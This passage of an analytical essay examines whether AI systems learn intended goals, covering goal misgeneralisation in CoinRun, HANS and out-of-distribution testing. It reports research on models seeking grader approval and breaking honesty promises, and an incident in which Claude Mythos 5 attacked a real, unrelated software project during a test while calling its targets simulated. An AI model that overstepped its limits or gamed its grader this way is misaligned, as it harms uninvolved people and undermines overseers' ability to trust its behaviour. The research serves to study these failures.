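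In one experiment in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the description of a task with the instruction "Please choose option A" (described in SciTechDaily's *did scientists overestimate ais ability to think like humans*). A participant who understood the instruction would choose A every time, but Centaur didn't. Liu and Ding suspect that it had learned patterns in the training data instead of what the tasks required. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises a similar suspicion. Such patterns could be quite simple. For example, if someone has pressed the left button in eight of the last ten rounds, a model can make a good guess about the next round without any information about what the buttons do.

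## Whether acting as intended shows that the intention was learned

Centaur's developers trained it to do what people do, but developers train most AI systems to do what someone wants. The same behaviour can come from different processes in these systems too. A system may do exactly what its designers wanted throughout training because it pursues their aim, or because it pursues something else that led to the same actions.

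Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. The intended goal is what the designers meant the reward to represent. A proxy is something else that coincides with this goal during training, so a system can earn the reward by pursuing the proxy. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) infer a system's goal from its behaviour, as whatever reward it appears to be maximising, so a system can have a goal in this sense without wanting anything.

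Goal misgeneralisation is the competent pursuit of the wrong goal in new conditions. It differs from a loss of skill. A taxi driver who takes a passenger swiftly to last week's address is still driving well, unlike one who gets lost. Langosco and colleagues think the competent failure may be more dangerous, because the system can use all its abilities to bring about a bad result. Goal misgeneralisation also differs from a badly chosen reward, because a system that misgeneralises scores badly on a reward that was right. A driver who takes the long way round because the firm pays by the mile, by contrast, earns the full reward, and the fault lies in what the firm pays for.

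Langosco and colleagues give a formal test for telling a wrong goal from lost skill. It compares the probability that a system would take a certain path if it were pursuing a goal, averaged over the possible goals, with the probability that it would take that path if it were following fixed responses with no goal, averaged over the possible sets of responses. The system has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward in the new conditions and the first probability is greater than the second on average. In a small grid world, one system headed for the place where the goal used to be, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing a goal. The probability was 0.07 for a system that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started from another square. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger worlds.

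### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game. A character starts at the far left of each level and has to reach a coin at the far right while avoiding obstacles that kill it on contact. The coin is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent (the system that plays) can train on a huge number of them and can't succeed by memorising a few.

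Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random reachable places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Some picked it up by accident on the way, so the researchers worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. The trained agents missed it somewhat less often, so the coin may have had a little influence on them.

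During training, going to the coin, going to the end wall and going right were the same behavior. Moving the coin showed that the agent wasn't mainly pursuing it, but not which of the other two goals it was pursuing. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made levels in which the character could pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right.

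The training method uses two parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. Someone who had examined only the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall. The actor and critic had learned different proxies for the coin from the same training.

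Small changes to the training levels made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of them, the agents went for the coin far more often in the test, and a larger share helped further. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level, after which the agent could find coins anywhere. A maze game required a larger change. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it still went to that corner when they moved the cheese. Spreading the cheese over a small area near the corner helped, but the agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent first trained only on levels with the coin at the end. It then continued learning in levels with the coin elsewhere, without any information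 about reward there, and came to pursue the coin.

Which proxy an agent learns probably depends on what is easiest to learn. In another game that Langosco and colleagues used, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so looking for keys helped the agent earn more reward. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still sought out every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Finding a key happens more often than opening a chest, which may make it easier to learn from. Langosco and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

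One can object that the CoinRun agent didn't do anything wrong. The 2018 paper describes the aim as collecting "the single coin that lies at the end of the level", and in the original game an agent that always heads for the end always goes the right way. A second maze experiment strengthens the objection. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. They call this goal misgeneralisation only if the designers meant it to collect lines. A person who had seen only the training mazes couldn't have known whether the designers meant the colour or the shape either. The designers' intention also covers cases they never showed the system, and the training reward doesn't specify what they intended in those cases.

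### Pleasing the grader

Designers who suspect that an agent is just running to the right can move a few coins during training. That doesn't work for every proxy. Developers train LLMs partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the outputs. A model could learn to produce whatever it expects the grader to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model acts like one that pursues their aim. If they add a case where the grader rewards something else, the reward-seeking model gets the higher score, so training on that case reinforces reward-seeking.

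Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed about the grader. They had an LLM write roughly 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, about each of two invented worlds. In the first, OpenAI's grader favours one way of writing a piece of code, and OpenAI's users favour another that works equally well. In the second, the preferences are swapped. The researchers continued training one copy of the model on documents from the first world and another copy on documents from the second, then gave both copies the same programming tasks. If each copy adopts the style it believes the grader favours, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

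The beliefs have to be opposed because models infer what one party wants from what another wants. Højmark and colleagues trained one test model to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that European law required a certain style, the model concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style. They also avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a model might not believe it, or might recognise a test and do what it thinks the testers hope to see.

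To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to three models they had trained, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party every time. On three other kinds of task, it wrongly showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader. They attribute these errors to how they trained that model, which had learned its role least well.

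They then studied four stages of one reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, none of which had safety training. Averaged over 14 kinds of programming task, the later stages sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Preferences among those three changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main kinds of task and uncertain on the other two.

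Another experiment tested whether the model would put honesty ahead of finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain editing tool, and then received a programming task that it could complete by using that tool. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Difference |
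| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model's honesty depended heavily on its beliefs about the grader. It broke its promise 9% of the time with one set of beliefs and 87% of the time with another, so anyone who saw only the 9% would probably think it fairly honest. Before it read any of the documents, its rate was already close to 87%, which fits a model that had come to expect a reward for finished tasks. A second task, in which the model had to decide whether to falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

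Training a model to believe something changes the model, so the results strictly apply only to the altered copies. Højmark and colleagues assume that the documents changed only the intended beliefs, but they didn't compare the copies with the originals across a wide range of other tasks. The copies sometimes failed to use the new beliefs during a task, even when they could state them when asked. A small difference might therefore mean that a model doesn't care about the grader, or only that it didn't use the belief.

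Højmark and colleagues examined whether the late model had simply absorbed the documents better, and found that this couldn't account for the change. The model's steady preferences among users, leadership and European law don't rule out that explanation by themselves, because a model that is indifferent between two parties will show no difference however well it has learned what they want. They studied a single training run and mostly short tasks, and they are unsure whether the method will work on future models, which might detect an implanted belief.

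### What Claude Mythos 5 answered and what it did

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model had internet access, that the usual safeguards were off, and that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case it tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

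The model had described the people it targeted as invented characters. If it thought they were part of the exercise, it may have been pursuing an acceptable goal but mistaken about the facts. The Institute was at first unsure when the model had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

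Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet access. During long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. They took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue the task from each edited summary or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

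After about four additions, the model answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the test. The additions should have led it not to attack, but they made no difference to how often it did. Even with all 16, it attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section directly telling it not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 runs.

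The situation alone doesn't explain the attacks. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that in Anthropic's replays from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. But other models also show a gap between answers and actions. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they tested often attacked in circumstances where they answered that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, since three models showed a clear gap when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

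This gap has several possible explanations. The model may not consider the harm while working on the task. In many of the runs in which models attacked, their written reasoning never mentioned possible harm to real people. The model may also convince itself that the target is simulated. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the situation was simulated. They take this as support for the hypothesis of "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue. Finally, the model may recognise the harm and go ahead anyway.

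Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Testing this would require details of the training that they didn't have. If so, Mythos 5 resembles the models that could define a rhyme scheme but not write in it, except that what it failed to apply was a judgement about harm. It is less certain that this is goal misgeneralisation in the strict sense, because some of the training may have rewarded finishing a task by any available means, in which case the reward was at fault.

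One weakness of the replays is that they really were simulations, so a model that suspected this was correct and might have behaved differently in a real case. That possibility is less reassuring given the original incident, in which Mythos 5 wrongly said its targets were simulated. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has said it is in a simulation. Good behaviour can mislead for a similar reason. A newer model, Opus 5.5, didn't attack in these replays, but this may be partly because it more often mentioned in its reasoning that someone might be testing its conduct.

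### Whether a wrong goal is a fact about behaviour

A functional theorist can accept all these results. Even before anyone moved the coin, the CoinRun agent was already disposed to run past it. On this view, having the wrong goal is a matter of what a system would do in cases nobody has tried. The formal definition that Langosco and colleagues use fits this view well, since it depends only on the paths a system takes and the rewards it earns. Someone who judged the agent by its behavior on the training levels was wrong about the function it computed, and can correct the mistake without examining the agent's internal workings.

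A mechanistic theorist will answer that designers need to know which untried cases to worry about, and that they can learn this only from the inner cause of the model's behavior. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that treats the grader's approval as an end in itself from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding further training that might change it. Their measurements can't separate the two, because both models do what the grader rewards while it has power over them. Once the grader can no longer affect the other aim, the second model has no reason to keep seeking its approval, and designers would not want to find this out by trial.

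This is a strong answer, but finding an inner state doesn't show that it causes the behaviour. The CoinRun critic assigned a high value to the wall, yet the agent ran through it. An investigator would have to show that the state controls what the system does in the cases that matter, which is again a claim about behaviour.

The behavior of Mythos 5 also gives reason to doubt that a system must have a single goal. It answered questions as if it respected the limits of the test, but it didn't act that way. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property that a model has on a particular range of inputs, since a model might think about graders while programming but not in ordinary conversation. A functional theorist can say the same of goals in general. Anyone who calls a system's goal intended or wrong must then specify the conditions, and the system could have learned the intention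 for only some of them.

The functional theorist seems to be right about what makes a goal wrong. If a system would do what its designers want in every possible case, it is hard to see why they should fear how it does so. But the functional account doesn't help designers choose which cases to test. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin because they suspected that position mattered, and Højmark and colleagues wrote documents about the grader because they already suspected that it influenced the model. Højmark and colleagues admit that something they didn't include, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence the model more than the grader does.

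## How a test outside the training data is meant to work

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke imagined a person who has never added a number as large as 57. He invented an operation, "quus", that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 in every other case. So 68 plus 57 is 125, but 68 quus 57 is 5. Someone could correctly answer all 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56 without giving any evidence about whether they were computing plus or quus.

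A single question can settle that if it includes a number of 57 or more. Someone who says that 57 and 1 make 58 isn't computing quus. But they might still be computing an operation that switches to 5 at 1,000 or, if a question about 1,000 rules that out, one that switches at a million. Right answers rule out functions that would have given different answers, but they never single out one function. A tester therefore learns more from one question to which two candidate functions give different answers than from thousands to which they give the same answer.

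Kripke asked what makes it true that a person means plus and not quus. He argued that a complete list of the answers the person would give couldn't settle this, partly because people make mistakes. A pupil who keeps forgetting to carry is adding badly, even if the answers fit some other function. The same question arises for an LLM that adds ten-digit numbers correctly but often gets thirty-digit numbers wrong. The function it computes isn't addition, but whether its wrong answers are slips depends on which rule one takes it to have learned.

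Nobody seriously suspects a person of computing quus, because nothing in their schooling would have led to it. Most of the infinitely many functions that fit an AI system's training data are equally far-fetched. Only those that training could easily have produced are worth testing for, and many of these are heuristics.

### The argument

Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out his answers with a hoof. In 1904 an official study concluded that his abilities were genuine, and he could perform even when his trainer was absent. Melanie Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that the psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been watching for small, involuntary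 changes of expression that showed when he had tapped enough. As long as the questioner knew the answer, counting and face-reading led to the same number of taps.

The case for testing AI systems on out-of-distribution (OOD) examples has the same form:

1. A heuristic gives right answers in training because it tracks something that is correlated with the right answer there.
2. The test breaks that correlation, so the heuristic now gives wrong answers.
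3. A system that has learned the intended rule doesn't depend on the correlation, so it still gives right answers.
4. Passing the test is therefore evidence that the system has learned the rule.

How strong this evidence is depends on two probabilities: that a system would pass if it had learned the rule, and that it would pass if it relied on a heuristic. Dividing one by the other gives a likelihood ratio:

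P(pass | rule) / P(pass | heuristic)

The upright bar means "given". By Bayes' theorem, a tester who sees a pass should multiply their starting odds by this ratio. Suppose the tester thinks the rule and the heuristic are equally likely, so the starting odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that a system with the rule would pass 95% of the time, allowing for slips, and a system with the heuristic 5% of the time. The ratio is 19, so after a pass the odds are 19 to 1, or a 95% chance that the system has the rule. A tester who thought at first that only one such system in ten learns the rule would start from odds of 1 to 9 and end at 19 to 9, or a 68% chance.

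If both systems would pass 95% of the time, as on an ordinary held-out test where the heuristic works as well as it did in training, the ratio is 1 and even a high score doesn't change the odds. The odds also stay the same if the test is so hard that both systems would pass only 2% of the time.

A test can be outside the training data and still fail to show which feature a network uses. Geirhos and colleagues' network classified shapes as stars or moons by their position in the picture. If the experimenters had repainted the shapes in a colour that was not in the training data but left them in their usual places, the pictures would have been out of distribution, but shape and position would both still have given the right answers.

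Adding questions helps only if they differ enough from one another. If each of ten independent questions has a ratio of 2, getting all ten right gives a ratio of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The ratios for a thousand sentences built on a single pattern can't be multiplied this way, because a system with an unforeseen trick for that pattern will get all thousand right.

### Sentence pairs in which word overlap misleads

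*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) applied this reasoning to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails, or implies, another. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A system could get this right by working out who paid whom, or by noticing that the words of the second sentence all appear in the first. But "The actor was paid by the judge" also contains those words, and it doesn't entail that the actor paid anyone.

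They suspected that systems would learn three related heuristics, which assume that a sentence entails:

- any sentence made from its words, so that "The doctor was paid by the actor" would entail "The doctor paid the actor"
- any unbroken run of its words, so that "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced"
- any complete grammatical unit inside it, so that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept"

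The standard training set, MNLI, does little to discourage such heuristics. Among its 392,702 sentence pairs, the word-overlap heuristic is right in 2,158 cases and wrong in 261. Always following it would therefore cause errors on less than 0.07% of the training set. Even those 261 cases may provide little correction, because 133 of them have a negation only in the first sentence ("I don't care" and "I care"), and a system could handle these with a separate rule for negation.

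The test set is called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), after the horse Clever Hans. It has 30,000 sentence pairs made from 30 templates, and the heuristics give the right answer for half the pairs. The researchers tried to ensure that nothing else would cause errors in a system that knew the grammar. They chose plausible combinations of nouns and verbs, and used only verbs that appeared in the relevant constructions at least 50 times in the training set.

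They tested four systems, including BERT, a Google language model that was among the best at the time. All four did well on the ordinary MNLI test, with BERT scoring about 84%. On HANS, the systems were almost always right when the heuristics gave the correct answer, but mostly scored below 10% when the heuristics misled, though guessing would have scored 50%. Scores that far below chance are more informative than a score of 50% would have been, because a merely confused system would sometimes have answered "no".

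HANS was also harder for people than the ordinary test. Ninety-five online participants averaged 76%, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the online participants did about equally well when the right answer was "yes" (75%) and when it was "no" (77%), so word overlap probably didn't cause their mistakes.

The researchers then added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training set, and most of the systems learned to do very well. This shows that the systems were able to make the distinctions. But HANS is a much weaker test of the retrained systems, because its sentences come from templates they were trained on. When the researchers left some templates out of the extra training, the results were mixed. BERT seems to have replaced one heuristic with another. It scored 0% on passive sentences that did entail the second sentence, probably because none of the passives in its extra training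 did.

### One hundred runs of the same training

A HANS score describes a single trained network, and another network trained the same way might have learned something else. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, checked this by training BERT on MNLI 100 times. All the runs began from the same pretrained model and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the small final layer that turns BERT's output into an answer.

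On the ordinary test, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Any two runs gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average. Of the 9,815 questions, there were 526 that all 100 runs got wrong. On the HANS cases where word overlap misleads, scores ranged from 5% to 55%. The table shows the different kinds of misleading case.

| Sentence pair (the first doesn't entail the second) | Lowest run | Highest run | Average |
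| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The doctor visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. / The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised. / The author saw the judge. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. / The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| The student was stopped by the doctor. / The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

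This is close to a real case of plus and quus. Systems that were indistinguishable on ordinary questions computed functions that differed widely on other questions. The ordinary score therefore gave almost no evidence about which function a system computed (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

The runs also seem to differ in how they reach their answers. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the runs as falling into two groups, one that used grammatical structure and another that treated a sentence more like a bag of words, ignoring word order. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that when a model is close to acquiring an ability, chance differences in training can lead to clusters of models that generalise differently and have different internal mechanisms. A developer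 who tests one run and releases another could therefore be wrong about the released one, even if the two have equal scores.

Even the best run got a third of the doctor-and-lawyer pairs wrong, and these should not be hard for anyone who understands the two sentences. It would therefore be too generous to say that the better group had learned the grammar.

### How later models do on HANS

BERT hasn't improved with age. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT with ordinary training still gets about 10%, 1% and 5% on the misleading cases for the three heuristics. The best of the training methods meant to discourage shortcuts, among those that didn't damage its other answers, raised these to 55%, 19% and 35%. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) reports that larger models rely less on word overlap, but the first large chat models don't fit that trend neatly.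 Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested several without giving them any examples to follow:

| Model | Word overlap gives the right answer | Word overlap misleads | Unbroken run misleads | Grammatical unit misleads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 100% | 74% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 54% | 96% | 74% | 76% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 99% | 42% | 6% | 1% |

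Mistral-7B did nearly as well as GPT-4 on the misleading cases, but it got only 54% right where word overlap gives the right answer, so it was inclined to say "no" to all these sentences. A system that always said "no" would score 100% on the misleading cases, which is why those cases alone make Mistral-7B look closer to GPT-4 than it is.

Yuan and colleagues concluded that larger models were more prone to shortcuts when the prompt didn't ask them to reason step by step, but the pattern isn't uniform. Without examples in the prompt, LLaMA2-13B did much worse than the smaller LLaMA2-7B on two of the three kinds of misleading case, but LLaMA2-70B did better than both on those two. Adding three examples from MNLI before each question lowered LLaMA2-70B's score on misleading word-overlap cases from 41% to 4% and raised LLaMA2-7B's from 40% to 75%. The prompt is part of a model's input, so a test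 with one kind of prompt samples only part of the function the model computes.

Overall scores need similar care, because a system that always answers "yes" gets 50% on HANS. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports a score of 52% for BERT, which answered "yes" to about 95% of the pairs. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 52.3% for Gemma 3 1B, a small model from 2025, but that score alone doesn't show whether the model was guessing or following the heuristics. GPT-4o scored 82%, which Min and colleagues raised to 87% by adding a formal diagram of each sentence's meaning to the text. They found that the diagrams exaggerated small differences between the sentences and led the model to answer "no" more often. On ordinary questions, the same diagrams cut its score from 91% to 75%.

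One way to avoid this problem is to score every answer against both the rule and the heuristic. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) does this with 160 syllogisms, checking whether a model's verdict matches the logic and whether it matches the believability of the conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the logic 99.6% of the time and believability about half the time, as one would expect if believability did not affect its verdicts. Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, matched believability 14.5 percentage points more often than it matched the logic.

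### Kinds of new case

HANS mostly uses familiar words and constructions in pairings that are rare in training. Tests can also be new in other ways, which expose different heuristics. The examples in this table are for a system trained on sums of two-digit numbers.

| What is new | Example | What it can expose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surface | The same sums in a story about apples | Reliance on familiar wording |
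| Combination | 36 + 59, after training on other sums with 36 and other sums with 59 | Recall of whole sums |
| Length or depth | Sums of ten-digit numbers | A method that works only up to a certain size |
| Rules | Arithmetic in base 8, where 36 + 25 = 63 | Habits tied to the usual rules |
| Task | Multiplication, explained as repeated addition | A routine that is useful for only one task |

Surface changes are the easiest to make, because the tester can keep the right answer and change the names. AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* applies this to tasks in which a model must find a rule that explains some examples. A "rule" that only lists the relevant objects by name fits the examples but fails when the testers rename the objects. GPT-5 Nano, using a medium amount of reasoning, gave shortcut answers of some kind in 368 of 1,000 tasks. None were among the 250 most basic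 tasks and 184 were among the 250 hardest, so a test with only the basic tasks would have found no shortcuts.

Testers can also change the numbers in a problem or add an irrelevant remark. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* reports that such remarks cut accuracy on school mathematics problems by up to 65% in a 2024 study by Apple, though the models in that study are now old. Changing surface details, like the names in a word problem, doesn't expose a heuristic that ignores them, such as always adding the numbers.

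New combinations separate features that went together in training, such as shape and position in the pictures of stars and moons. They are useful for exposing a system that treats features it usually sees together as a single feature. They can also expose a rule that ignores order, such as that of a program that only counts brackets and would therefore accept ")(" as balanced.

Longer or more deeply nested inputs can expose methods that work only for small cases. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tested models on sentences with clauses nested up to six levels deep. "The cat that the dog chased meowed" has one level. The paper paired each plausible sentence with an implausible one that had the same grammar, such as one about doctors delivering mail. DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash did about equally well on both kinds at one or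 two levels. From three levels on they did better on the plausible sentences, and by six levels the average gap was over 9 percentage points. A test with only shallow sentences would have missed the models' reliance on plausibility.

Greater depth also makes the rule harder to apply. Accuracy in that study fell from about 80% at one level of depth to between 24% and 52% at six levels, so low scores on deep sentences are weak evidence on their own. The gap in accuracy between plausible and implausible sentences is better evidence, because the two kinds are equally deep. People in a small pilot study also found deep sentences difficult, but plausibility helped them at some levels and hindered them at others.

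Changing the rules tests whether a system can set aside what is usually true. One of Mitchell's experiments began with puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Her group then gave people and GPT models the same kind of puzzle with a reordered alphabet. Mitchell reports that people did about as well as before and the models did substantially worse. A system can fail such a test because it misreads the new rules or because it can't reason by them. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) tests these abilities separately. Most of its models could match the altered rules of a programming language to plain descriptions almost perfectly but had trouble reasoning by those rules, so they had not simply misread them.

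New tasks, such as Chollet's puzzles, are meant to rule out the widest range of prepared routines. The results can be hard to interpret, though, because a new task often needs several abilities at once. For example, a system that adds perfectly may fail to multiply by repeated addition because it loses track of how many times it has added.

### What counts as outside

Companies often keep the training data of commercial LLMs secret, which makes it even harder to know what lies outside it. Mitchell mentions two ways a test can fail to be new. The questions themselves may have been in the training data, which researchers call contamination. Or the model may have seen questions similar enough to work out the answers from them, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval. HANS runs the first risk because its creators put the whole dataset online in 2019, so a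 high score from a model trained on more recent text is hard to interpret.

Keeping the questions private deals with contamination but not with approximate retrieval. *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, from Spain's national distance-learning university (UNED), reports that models did slightly better on a private set of exam questions than on MMLU, a well-known public one. That suggests exposure to the public questions wasn't the main reason for their scores. But when the researchers changed the answer options so that a model had to rule out all the others to find the right one, accuracy fell by 10% to 93%, and several large models did worse than chance. Some of this drop may come from the new format being harder for anyone, so the drop isn't a precise measure of retrieval.

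Another solution is to generate test cases at random. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of 20-digit numbers, and a training text of 100 trillion tokens can contain only a tiny fraction of them, so a randomly chosen sum of this size is almost certainly new. Similarly, in RELIC, a test described by The Decoder, a program generates a grammar and strings of symbols, and the model must decide whether each string follows the grammar's rules. Accuracy dropped sharply as the grammars and strings became more complex, even for reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1.

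A random sum is a new example of a familiar kind of problem. Long addition and exercises with formal grammars both appear in countless textbooks. Whether such a problem counts as outside the training data depends on how broadly one defines the kind of problem, and even full access to the data would not settle that.

The argument works if the rule and the heuristic give different answers, even without a strict boundary around the training data. The 261 misleading cases in MNLI were inside the training data, and cases like them could still distinguish the rule from word overlap. Newness matters because a model could also pass by memorisation or approximate retrieval. If it might have seen a question, P(pass | heuristic) goes up and a pass is weaker evidence for the rule. A tester who can't say whether a case is "outside" can still ask how likely the model would be to pass it without the rule.

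### Whether the premises hold

The argument assumes a single heuristic, but a tester seldom knows which heuristics a system might have. Suppose that a system without the rule has an 80% chance of relying on word overlap and a 20% chance of relying on something nobody has thought of. Word overlap passes the test 1% of the time and the unknown heuristic 90% of the time. P(pass | heuristic) is then 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.188. If a system with the rule passes 95% of the time, the ratio of P(pass | rule) to P(pass | heuristic) is about 5, whereas a tester who had considered only word overlap would have calculated 95.

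Heuristics can also work together. The language models that do arithmetic with many partial rules correctly answer sums that no single rule could. A system may therefore pass a test that defeats one of its heuristics, because enough of the others still work.

Psychologists have long had the same trouble with infants. In a 2007 study that Mitchell describes, infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and then mostly reached for the helper. The researchers had checked that the infants weren't just drawn to upward movement, but a control rules out only the explanations that someone has thought of. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scene. When it bounced in both scenes, infants chose the two puppets equally often. The original study's first author replied that the new scenes may have hidden what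 the climber was trying to do. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

A system with the relevant knowledge may also fail the test. Delbari and Pilehvar (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy: Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Generalization in NLI Models*, trained BERT on MNLI, and it scored 32% on the misleading HANS cases. They then trained a simple classifier on the network's internal encodings of HANS sentences, and it separated the pairs that entail from the pairs that don't with about 96% accuracy. With shuffled labels, its accuracy was only 56%. They conclude that BERT had encoded the difference, but that the last part of the network, which turns encodings into answers, labelled both kinds as entailment. If so, and if having the rule means encoding the difference, P(pass | rule) is lower than it looks. A sceptic can reply that the classifier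 may have learned to recognise the templates behind the HANS sentences, since there are only 30.

Delbari and Pilehvar also tested whether the failure came from a correlation in the training data. They removed training examples until word overlap no longer predicted the answer. BERT's accuracy on misleading cases rose from 32% to 49%, but on the other cases it fell from 98% to 79%, and its overall score hardly changed. The correlation therefore seems to explain only part of BERT's failure on HANS.

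### Who decides what should not matter

Every OOD test assumes that certain changes shouldn't affect the answer, or should affect it in a particular way. Renaming the people in a sum about apples shouldn't change the total. Changing "whale" to "goldfish" in a question about breathing air also only swaps one noun for another, but it does change the right answer. The tester has to know enough about the subject to tell these changes apart, and nothing in the training data marks the difference. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent preferred a yellow gem to a red line, which was a failure only if the intended goal was defined by shape rather than color.

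Chen and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, ask whether this brings the functional and mechanistic accounts together in practice. If evaluators must specify "which features are relevant and what invariances should hold", then their tests of ability may already depend on assumptions about how a system should represent things. (An invariance is a respect in which the answer should stay the same when something else changes.)

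Someone who cares only about answers still has to think about processes to work out which answers to check. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen could design HANS only because they had a hypothesis about what BERT might be doing instead of using the grammar. They also expected systems with different designs to use different heuristics, since one of the four they tested had no information about word order. A mechanistic theorist, in turn, needs to know which differences between inputs matter before they can say whether an inner state represents the right thing.

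But the functional and mechanistic accounts are connected only through how people choose and interpret tests. The requirement that changing the names should not change the total is about the function a system computes, meaning which output it gives for each input. One can check it without any view about what goes on inside. Two systems can satisfy every such requirement and still reach their answers differently, as Ann and Ben do when they sort their cards.

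## What failure outside the training data shows

Some of the clearest failures outside the training data come from small models that researchers built for testing. The researchers know the training data and the true rules, so they can say exactly where a model goes wrong, but interpreting the failure is much harder. In 2024 a model that gave taxi directions seemed to have learned a nonsensical map of Manhattan, but in 2026 another group found an accurate map inside it.

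### Taxi routes in Manhattan

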